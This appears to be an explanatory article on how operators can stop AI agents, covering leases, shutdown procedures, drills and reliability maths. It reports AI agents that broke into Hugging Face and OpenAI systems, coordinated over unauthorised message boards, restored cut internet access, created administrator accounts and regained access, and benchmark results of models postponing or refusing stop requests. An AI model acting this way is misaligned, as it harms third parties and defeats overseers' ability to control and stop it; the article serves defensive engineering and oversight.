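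A lease helps only if a person or system can withhold the renewal. If the controller renews every lease automatically and the duty manager's dashboard loses contact with the controller, the workers will keep receiving permission. So the controller may need its own lease, such as one the duty manager renews at the start of each shift.

### Expiring permission in the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this kind of permission into AI accelerators. Petrie is concerned with stolen or diverted chips, which may be in unknown locations and have no internet connection, so there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal. The signal can't reliably reach the fourth worker either, although nobody is hiding it.

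Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits that Petrie calls security blocks. Every block controls some essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
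3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief can't restore it by restarting the chip. To use the chip without a licence, the thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

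This design wouldn't stop the wholesaler's agent in time. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give owners time to restore a lost connection or use a storage device to carry licences to the chips. A chip could therefore run for days after the authoriser refuses a new licence. The design would also stop everything running on that chip, including other customers' work.

Anyone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. He leaves open who those parties should be.

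*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such hardware mechanisms largely theoretical and quotes Petrie's own warning that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the ones already in use.

Petrie's blocks count operations instead of seconds, and the wholesaler could use that idea now. Counting operations limits the amount of work directly and doesn't depend on a clock. Suppose each worker's 30-second lease also allows no more than three orders. On a normal day, when the workers together place a few hundred orders an hour, they would rarely reach the limit. In a fault, the four of them could send at most 12 orders after their last renewals, compared with 121 under the time limit alone. But a real seasonal rush might exceed the limit too.

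### Failing closed and failing open

The lease can cause unwanted stops. If the controller crashes for a minute, all four workers stop, although nothing is wrong with them.

More controllers can reduce this problem, but they make the stop harder. Suppose there are three:

| Who must agree to renew a lease | Controller crashes the agents survive | Controllers that must refuse for a stop |
|---|---|---|
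| Any one | Two | Three |
| Any two | One | Two |
| All three | None | One |

If any one of the three controllers can renew the agents' permission to run, the manager's stop order has to reach all three, and a broken link to one of them leaves the agents running. Requiring two controllers to renew is often a sensible compromise. A business that can easily go an hour without its agents might prefer to require all three.

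When a component can't determine whether to allow an action, it *fails closed* if it blocks the action and *fails open* if it allows it. The leases fail closed. The air brakes at Lac-Mégantic failed open, because they released when they lost pressure. Many heavy lorries have parking brakes that fail closed. A spring applies the brake and air pressure holds it off, so a leak keeps the lorry where it is.

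A system should fail closed when an unwanted action would do more harm than a missing one. For example, paying an invoice twice may be hard to reverse, while paying it a day later does little harm. If stopping is more dangerous than continuing, the system should fail open. An AI system that passes alarms from patients' monitors to nurses should keep doing so if it loses contact with its controller, since a false alarm is much less dangerous than a missed one.

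The same agent often needs to fail closed for some actions and fail open for others. The wholesaler's new orders should fail closed. Cancellations should fail open, because blocking them would keep staff from repairing the damage. The care homes' food orders need something in between. If no clerk is on duty, a simple program could send the last order list a person approved, for one day only. It would need no model and could do little harm, since the list is fixed.

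Operators should also find out what their existing components do when a service they depend on fails. A gateway might forward every request if the service that checks permissions doesn't respond, because its designers wanted to avoid outages. That gateway would offer no protection during such a failure, even if it works correctly the rest of the time.

An attacker who disrupts the controller can halt the business if the agents fail closed, or keep a hijacked agent running if they fail open. Frequent false stops are also a danger, because staff who tire of them may lengthen the leases or switch off the check.

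### Eight servers at Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost control of the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The software contained no AI, but its failure was much like that of a runaway AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its October 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

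Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start that day. A technician copied the code to seven of the servers that routed orders but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The new code responded to a marker in incoming orders. On the eighth server, the same marker activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once those had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares, which broke this stop. Knight did not test Power Peg again, and nobody noticed the fault for seven years.

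When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders continuously. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

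The attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so incoming orders then activated Power Peg on all eight servers. The system kept sending orders because staff were trying to diagnose the fault in the live market. Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident.

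If staff had first cut the router's connections to the exchanges, the firm would have stopped accumulating unwanted shares, and staff could have looked for the cause without adding to the losses. The firm would still have held billions of dollars of those shares, so the halted system would not yet have been in a safe state.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. If the gateway had enforced that limit, it would have been a deterministic stop that worked before anyone understood the fault.

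A lease alone might not have saved Knight. The eighth server could still communicate with the rest of the firm, so a controller that renewed leases automatically would have kept renewing its lease. The controller would have had to be set to stop renewal under certain conditions, such as a breached limit or an unexpected version of the code. If Knight had introduced lease checks in the same update, the eighth server would not have received them and would have kept trading without a lease. This is a strong reason to have the gateway enforce the lease, because then a worker that missed the update can't send anything.

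## Stopping work the agent has handed on

A gateway that enforces leases keeps the wholesaler's workers from sending anything new, but it does not recall work the agent has already passed to another program or company. An agent that runs for weeks builds up a lot of this work, and most of it continues without the agent.

| Work handed on | In the wholesaler's case | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A delegated task | The other firm's agent is comparing prices | The other firm cancels the comparison |
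| A schedule | A server will place a restocking order at 6 a.m. on Monday | Staff delete the entry from the server's timer |
| A launched program | A script checks one supplier's website every minute | Staff kill the script on whichever machine it runs |
| A saved instruction | A target of 400 cases of rice sits in memory that several agents read | Staff remove the target and find out which agents have used it |
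| An accepted request | A supplier has confirmed an order and booked a lorry | The supplier agrees to cancel |

The wholesaler controls the timer, the script and the shared memory. For the price comparison and the lorry, it has to ask another company.

### Coordinated shutdown

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a procedure for ending an agent together with everything it has started. Lu, who works at the Australian research agency CSIRO, calls this *coordinated shutdown*. She designed it for test environments, where evaluators sometimes relax a model's safeguards to see how it behaves, but an ordinary deployment can use the same steps:

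1. While the agents work, the environment around them records every task they start, delegate or schedule, and the permissions each task uses. The agents can't alter these records or the shutdown controls.
2. When a stopping condition is met, the shutdown controller looks up all the work connected with the agents.
3. The controller cancels tasks that are running or waiting.
4. It disables schedules, along with any saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work.
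5. It revokes the access that the agents and their tasks were using.
6. An independent verifier looks for surviving processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work.

If another agent has already acted on a saved instruction, the controller may have to stop that agent's work too.

Every step after the first depends on records that someone set up long before the emergency. The wholesaler's gateway could keep many of these records because it handles every outgoing request. It would miss a script that a worker launches on its own machine, so the servers need to log new processes too. Lu notes that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work. For example, if the wholesaler's staff can't tell which agent created a timer entry, they may have to disable every timer on the server, including the one that runs the nightly backup.

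The verifier is needed because a controller can send a cancellation that has no effect. The dashboard that displayed "stopped" while the fourth worker kept ordering had this fault. A verifier would count the processes on each machine and test whether a supplier's website still accepts the revoked login. It can be a simple program even if the agent is very capable, because checking whether a process is running doesn't require understanding the agent's task. Lu adds that neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records.

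A successful check covers only what the verifier examined. If the wholesaler has forgotten a server, the verifier will probably not look there either. Checking also takes time, so in an emergency Lu would have the verifier start after the shutdown rather than delay it.

### When stopping the agent starts something else

Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when a regular signal from the agent stops. Such a program may have an innocent purpose. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering agent sends a signal to a script once a minute. If the signal stops for three minutes, the script treats the agent as crashed and places a large emergency order to keep the shelves stocked.

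If staff kill the agent at 2 p.m. and then start looking for related programs, the script will still place its order by 2:03. If the search takes ten minutes, they will find the script seven minutes after the order.

Lu's procedure therefore disables the triggered task before it stops the agent. But the agent is still running in the meantime and might launch the script again. The wholesaler can prevent this by working in the following order:

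1. Block the agent from starting, delegating or scheduling anything, but let its signal through to the script.
2. Disable the script and confirm that it has ended.
3. Stop the agent.
4. Check again after three minutes, in case a second script was waiting for the same signal.

The exception in the first step is easy to overlook. If staff cut the agent's whole network connection, the signal stops and the script places its order, just as it would if they killed the agent.

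Silence also triggers leases, but they stop activity, whereas this script starts it. An operator that uses both needs to know which effect silence has on each program.

Staff don't always have time for this sequence. If the agent is leaking customer records, they should close the gateway first, then kill the agent, and only then search for scripts. A script they don't know about may still run, but the gateway will block its order. This protection fails if the script has a supplier's password and its own route to the internet.

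If an activity has to continue, Lu says a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. So the clerk who takes over the care homes' food should have the current list of standing orders before anyone stops the agent.

### A payment agent during a stop

Suppose the wholesaler also has an agent that pays invoices, and a fault makes it prepare two payments for each. The bookkeeper stops it at 2 p.m., while it is working through 20 invoices and therefore 40 payments.

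| State at 2 p.m. | Invoices | Payments | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent, in the agent's queue | 8 | 16 | Clear the queue and pay each invoice once by hand |
| Pending, accepted by the bank for tomorrow | 5 | 10 | Cancel one payment in each pair before the bank's deadline |
| Pending, sent but with no reply | 1 | 2 | Find out from the bank what happened |
| Completed | 6 | 12 | Ask each supplier to return or credit one payment |

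Ending the agent's processes and clearing its queue stops only the 16 payments it has not yet sent to the bank. The bank already holds the ten scheduled payments and will send them tomorrow, even if the agent's login no longer works. Staff need a separate login to cancel these, as they do to cancel supplier orders. They also have to choose which to cancel, because cancelling all ten would leave five suppliers unpaid.

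The bank may have carried out neither, one or both of the payments for the invoice with no reply, so staff look up the two payment references. If neither payment went through, they pay the invoice, and if both did, they ask for one back.

They also have to correct the wholesaler's own accounts. The agent stopped before recording a result, so the accounts still list this invoice as unpaid. If the bank did pay it, the next program that settles unpaid invoices will pay it again.

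The 12 completed payments are beyond the wholesaler's control. Six were correct, and correcting the other six depends on the suppliers' cooperation. A regular supplier will probably deduct the extra amount from its next invoice, but a fraudster who had sent a false invoice would keep the money.

Many payment services let the sender avoid most of this work by attaching a unique reference, called an *idempotency key*. The service carries out only one payment for each reference. If the wholesaler's program derives the reference from the invoice number, the service will reject the second payment in every pair. Staff can also safely resend a payment that received no reply. The program should generate the reference, because a model might output a different one for the duplicate.

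### Pausing several agents together

The payment agent receives its work from the ordering agent, which sends it a numbered message whenever an invoice falls due. Suppose each agent saves its state every 30 seconds, at its own times, and staff pause both by killing them and later restarting each from its last save. Either of two errors can follow:

- The ordering agent last saved before it sent message 58, but the payment agent saved after paying that invoice. On restarting, the ordering agent sends the message again and the wholesaler may pay twice.
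- The ordering agent saved after sending message 58, but the payment agent last saved before receiving it. The ordering agent's record shows the message as sent, the payment agent has no trace of it, and nobody pays.

The two agents' saved states are each correct but inconsistent with each other. For a consistent pause, every message that one agent has recorded as received must appear in the sender's record as sent. Messages still in transit must be saved too.

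If messages travel only from the ordering agent to the payment agent, staff can pause the ordering agent first, wait for its last messages to arrive, and then pause the payment agent. When agents send messages in both directions, the programs around the models can use markers:

1. The controller orders every agent's program to take no new tasks.
2. Each program finishes its current step and sends a marker to every other program. It sends nothing after that.
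3. It stores any messages that arrive in the meantime without acting on them.
4. Once it has received a marker from every other program, it saves its state and halts.

This works if the network delivers messages between any two programs in the order they were sent, because no message can then arrive after the marker.

A crashed agent will never send its marker, and the others would wait for it indefinitely. The controller therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 20 seconds, after which every program that still works saves its state and halts. Staff can then use the message numbers to repair any mismatch between the saved records. If the ordering agent's record ends at message 57 and the payment agent's at 55, messages 56 and 57 still need to be delivered. If the payment agent's record instead ends at 58, staff have to mark message 58 as sent before they restart the ordering agent.

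Agents may also share a database, and a pause could interrupt one after it has added a delivery to the stock table but before it has marked the order as received. The database can prevent this partial update by grouping the two changes into a transaction, which it applies completely or not at all. It should also release any lock the paused agent holds on those records so that the clerk who takes over can edit them.

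The gateway should stay closed during this process so that the agents can reconcile their records without sending anything outside the company. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal a mismatch between them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends drills in which agents must stop while working together.

### Stopping the Hugging Face intrusion

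In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, and for several days neither company knew enough to stop all of the activity.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to The Record, the company disclosed on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems and replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't end their processes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July.

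OpenAI had received warnings before the intrusion. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had restored their unauthorised message board and their internet access.

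The model driving most of this activity had trained while agents were using an earlier message board. Rebuilding the server cleared the old messages, but it may not have removed what the model had learned from using them. Another team at OpenAI had seen agents using the board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know how significant this was.

The next alert came on 19 July:

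| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of credentials |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account |

The first stop came five and a half hours after the alert, and the administrator account remained for more than seven hours after that stop began. Early on 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. Lu's warning about saved state also applies here, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

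The two companies had to combine their records to find the source of the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai), which relies partly on unnamed sources, puts the companies' first communication about the hack at around 20 July. That is consistent with these dates if the customer enquiry is not counted. If the agents had carried some sign of who ran them, Hugging Face might have been able to ask OpenAI to stop them a week earlier.

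Even inside OpenAI, finding every copy of the model took time. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI identified another version, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down.

Stopping the leading agent would not have been enough either, because the agents working on its assignments could have continued after it stopped. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they estimated that the leading agent had issued hundreds of assignments and that the recipients often delegated further work. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine contained assignments that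 led back to the leading agent.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is developing infrastructure that ends a test if staff don't respond promptly to an alert, and tools that can halt tests across the company by agent, workload or type of test. It also plans to specify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems or allow a restart. The company estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

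METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's own inquiry and limited it to the week of the attack. That week did not include the decision of 27 June or the search for remaining copies in late July, so the public account of how OpenAI stopped its agents comes largely from OpenAI.

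### The US guidance

NIST wrote its ten voluntary practices of October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An executive order had directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The three agencies therefore call it an "SI control incident" when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

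The definition leaves out actions that an attacker causes by feeding instructions to the agent. An operator would still have to stop that agent, and its scheduled tasks would be just as hard to find.

Several of the practices concern stopping and restarting. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe them as follows:

- In preparation, operators should identify and restrict the ways in which an agent's activity could persist or restart, and build means to block, contain or terminate it quickly.
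- Shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that are down or that somebody has tampered with.
- After a stop, operators should preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its working environment as far as an investigation needs them.
- Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

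Under the second practice, an operator may need to stop agents that seem to be working normally, because nobody can observe them. The last practice covers OpenAI's situation on 7 July, when it resumed testing. Checking the network restrictions might have helped, but the agents regained internet access through previously unknown flaws, which a routine check could easily have missed.

In TechRadar, the security vendor's co-founder also complains that the practices leave out the organisations that agents break into. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 affected an outside party. Hugging Face was one of these.

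### Copies elsewhere and lasting effects

The agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying model weights or running a model where nobody monitors it. If a copy runs on somebody else's hardware, the operator can't end its processes or withhold its leases, but can reject its credentials, refuse its requests and ask the hardware's owner to shut it down. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the model's weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which it could do because it held those copies.

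A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up this option. That may not matter much if the wholesaler's ordering agent fails because of a bad price list, since other companies' copies of the model are unaffected. It matters a great deal if the fault is in the model itself, because every company running a copy has to stop its own. Petrie's chip licences could in principle reach such copies, but they would need hardware that doesn't yet exist.

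The July intrusion also had effects that shutting down the agents couldn't undo. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but deleting the test data from the public dataset wouldn't remove any copies other people had made.

Lu concludes that operators need to prevent such effects at the outer boundary. One way is to delay actions that are hard to reverse. In the earlier calculation, detection, decision and shutdown took 11 minutes. If the wholesaler's gateway held every payment for 30 minutes, all the payments the faulty agent had requested would still be waiting there after the shutdown, and staff could cancel them. Suppliers would be paid half an hour later.

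## Testing the stop and estimating how often it fails

If the wholesaler's gateway stops forwarding orders, staff find out within hours because no supplier confirms anything. But they won't discover that the button for closing the gateway is broken until somebody presses it. Engineers call this a *hidden failure*, because the component seems normal until somebody needs it.

Hidden failures build up as people change the system around the stop. A developer adds a fifth worker but forgets to put it on the list the stop script reads. The script's login expires. A supplier moves to a new website, where the old command for ending a session does nothing. The agent orders rice just as well after each change, so nobody complains. At Knight Capital, the code that should have ended Power Peg's orders stayed broken for seven years because nobody was using it.

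The remedy is to use the stop regularly and check that it works.

### How often to test

*Failure on demand* is the event that somebody orders a stop and it does not take effect. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, uses an approximation for its probability:

probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

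The stop works immediately after a successful test. Just before the next test, the chance that it has broken is roughly the failure rate times the time between tests. If someone needs the stop at a random moment, the chance that it is broken is on average about half that.

Suppose the wholesaler's stop path has one hidden failure every two years on average, a rate of 0.5 a year. With yearly tests, the approximation gives 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2, or 25 per cent. This is a little too high, because a stop that has already broken can't break again before the next test. For a constant failure rate λ and a test interval T, the exact formula is:

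1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

It gives 21 per cent. With weekly tests, both formulas give about 0.5 per cent. If the wholesaler needs the stop once a year, it would fail about once every five years with yearly tests and about once every 200 years with weekly tests.

Nobody should take the two centuries literally, because the calculation rests on assumptions that an AI deployment may not meet:

- The failure rate is constant. That is reasonable for valves and relays, but software doesn't wear out. It usually fails because somebody changed something, and changes come in bursts. Staff should therefore test after every change as well as every week. Lu likewise asks for a renewed check whenever the relevant configuration changes.
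- The test finds every hidden failure. If the weekly test covers nine-tenths of them and only a yearly test finds the rest, the chance of failure on demand rises from 0.5 to about 2.9 per cent.
- Staff repair the stop at once. If the agent keeps running during repairs that take a week, the chance rises to about 1.4 per cent, so it is safer to pause the agent until the stop works again.
- The stop is no more likely to be broken when somebody needs it than at other times. But a cloud outage might corrupt the agent's price data and take down the dashboard in the same minute.

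### Two channels and their shared causes

A second way to stop the agent should help. Suppose the wholesaler can stop new orders either by closing the gateway or by revoking the workers' credentials. If these two channels fail independently and staff test both every week, the chance that both are broken when somebody needs them is about 0.003 per cent.

This is slightly more than 0.5 per cent squared (0.0025 per cent) because staff test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them half a week apart would reduce the figure to about 0.002 per cent.

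In practice, some events break both channels. The last column assumes that this is true of one failure in ten.

| Test interval | One channel | Two independent channels | Two channels, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 21% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| A month | 2.1% | 0.06% | 0.25% |
| A week | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.05% |

With weekly tests, shared failures make the pair about 16 times more likely to fail and account for about 95 per cent of the remaining risk. A third channel would hardly help if the same events could break it too. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a fiftieth would lower the risk to about 0.013 per cent. It is probably better to test more often before building anything new, since in the table one channel with weekly tests is more reliable than two independent channels with yearly tests.

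An AI deployment offers many opportunities for shared failures:

- One login service checks both the manager who presses the button and the program that closes the gateway.
- Both channels run in one cloud region.
- Both read the same list of workers, which omits the fifth.
- One faulty software update reaches both on the same night.
- Both alert the same duty manager, whose phone is off.

Some shared causes of failure are not visible to the operator. An executive at a software vendor points out in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that a company that moves its AI work to a data centre in Frankfurt may still depend on login and monitoring services elsewhere and on one global cloud provider. Two channels that look separate on the wholesaler's diagram may both rely on the same cloud provider. Staff can check by switching off one service at a time in a test copy and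 seeing which channels stop working.

The agent can also cause both channels to fail together. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents created an administrator account on the company's internal systems. An agent with that kind of access might disable both channels just when staff need them. Failure rates measured during normal operation don't include this risk.

### How much a run of clean drills can prove

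The wholesaler doesn't know that its stop path has one hidden failure every two years, but drills can provide some evidence. If each drill has a probability p of failing, the chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For more than a few dozen drills, this limit is about 3/n.

| Clean drills in a row | 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate |
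|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single success is therefore weak evidence that a stop procedure is reliable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test of cyber agents and, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The stop worked under real pressure, but a procedure that fails most of the time could also have worked once.

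The wholesaler needs about 300 drills without a failure to support a claim that the stop fails less than 1 per cent of the time. At one drill a week, this would take nearly six years. By then staff would have replaced much of the system, so the early drills would provide little evidence about the current one. Automated drills in a test copy could run every day and reach 300 in ten months. A script that revokes a dummy login every hour and checks that the gateway rejects it would complete 300 checks in under two weeks, but its results apply only to that login and that gateway.

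If one of the drills fails, the wholesaler needs about 470 in total to support the same claim. Even that number is too low, because staff will presumably repair whatever failed, and the earlier drills will then have tested a stop path that no longer exists.

Operators could pool their results. The US agencies that published guidance in October 2026 ask organisations to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. A near-miss is an event with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident, according to National Law Review. A stop that worked only on the second attempt could be worth reporting on the same principle. Pooling would help most where operators use the same gateway product, since one company's drills provide little evidence about another company's homemade script.

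The 3/n rule also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies. Three hundred successful drills on weekday mornings, with every component working, give no upper limit on how often the stop would fail at night with the network down.

### A drill that breaks components on purpose

Engineers test for partial failure by *fault injection*, deliberately disabling a component and watching how the rest of the system responds. The wholesaler can do this in a test copy of its system connected to dummy supplier websites that record every order they receive. Before the drill, staff fill the queue with harmless orders, delegate a price comparison to a second agent and schedule a restocking order. While the agent is working, they disable one component and press the stop button.

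| What staff break | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| The link between the controller and one worker | The other three halt within five seconds. The fourth sends nothing after 35.3 seconds, and the dashboard shows it as unknown. |
| The login service | The gateway refuses every new order within five seconds, although the old credentials still work. |
| The controller | Every lease runs out, and no order takes effect after 35.3 seconds. |
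| The setting that keeps a supervisor from restarting workers | A restarted worker gets no lease and sends nothing. |
| The cloud region that hosts the dashboard | The duty manager orders the stop by another route, which works within the same limit. |
| One worker's clock, by suspending its machine for ten minutes | The gateway rejects the order that the worker sends on waking. |

If the stop path has ten components, one can fail in ten ways and two can fail together in 45. Weekly drills that test one combination each could cover all 55 in about a year. Staff should also vary when they press the button, because stopping an agent halfway through a payment is a different problem from stopping one that is comparing prices.

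The main measurement is the time between the stop command and the last purchase order that reaches a dummy supplier. Staff can't get this from the dashboard, because it may show "stopped" while a worker is still placing orders. They should also count the orders sent in that time and check that queued, delegated and scheduled work has ended. They can also leave a decoy login on a server that the stop should cut off. If anybody uses the login after the stop, some access has survived.

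Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of it. Tsipursky recommends repairing whatever failed before giving the agent more permissions.

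The people who built the stop shouldn't decide whether it passed. An independent verifier can do most of the checking. Tsipursky suggests an outside evaluator as well, because a service provider may report that everything is healthy when it isn't. California may eventually require something similar. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the state's governor asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks of whether they work.

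Staff should write down the pass conditions before the drill starts. One late order is a failure, even if it did no harm. The stop also fails if it halts the customer-service chatbot, which is outside its scope, or if no clerk takes over the care homes' food. Eurasia Review similarly proposes that defence programmes show they can keep essential functions going without the AI. The stop also fails if resetting the button restarts the workers.

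In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire proposed a *stand-down drill* for organisations in national security and critical infrastructure. The organisation orders its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. It should not give agents access to its systems until they pass. The agents must take the test as a team. Those that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. A stand-down drill with every component working would still miss the broken link to the wholesaler's fourth worker, so operators also need fault injection.

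A drill in a test copy can't harm real suppliers, but the copy may differ from the real system. At Knight, tests on any of the seven correctly updated servers would have missed the old code on the eighth. The wholesaler should therefore break components in the test copy and also stop the live system normally, perhaps at four on a Sunday morning. The official guidance focuses more on test environments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures but does not cover live systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say its practices may apply to those who deploy them.

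According to The Vanguard USA, the three agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. An AI attacker might find combinations of failures that staff would not think of. The agencies would allow this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm a critical system.

### What false stops cost

Each added channel is also another way to stop the agent by mistake. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio warns that a switch could cause disruption and economic harm if somebody triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. The wholesaler can estimate how much harm a mistaken stop of its own agent would cause.

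Suppose each channel causes one false stop a year, and each false stop costs the wholesaler £2,000 in staff time and late deliveries. With weekly tests, adding a second channel reduces the chance that the stop fails when needed from about 0.48 to 0.05 per cent. If the wholesaler needs the stop once a year, the second channel is worth the extra £2,000 only if a failed stop would cost more than about £470,000. One channel may be enough for an agent that can spend a few thousand pounds a day, but Knight lost hundreds of times the £470,000 threshold in a morning.

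The wholesaler could instead require both channels to agree before anything stops. That would prevent most false stops, but a failure in either channel would then block a necessary stop, and the probability of failure on demand would double to about 1 per cent.

A drill should include stop orders that should fail. Staff can send a forged order from an account that has no authority to stop the agent, and check that the agent keeps working. They should also record every false stop on the live system and its cause, because frequent false stops are expensive and may also affect an agent's incentive to accept a stop.

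### Testing whether models comply

Most of the steps so far don't depend on what the model does. Operators may still want to know whether it will stop when somebody asks, especially if they plan to give it time to finish its current task.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turn any record of an agent's work into a test of whether the model stops when asked. They cut a recorded session off at some point, insert a request to stop and see what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone or refuse. It can also choose to ask a controlling program to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

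The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded work sessions between developers and coding agents. The six requests ranged from a plain instruction to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly reached its text limit. The researchers tested each request at ten points in every task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests.

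On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely between models, and the signature check also affected them. In an earlier set of runs, the same requests arrived as plain text that the model couldn't verify. The researchers also planted a false emergency halt, again with no signature check, in files and database results that the agents read during their tasks. In those runs, an agent that stopped had made a mistake. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

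| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
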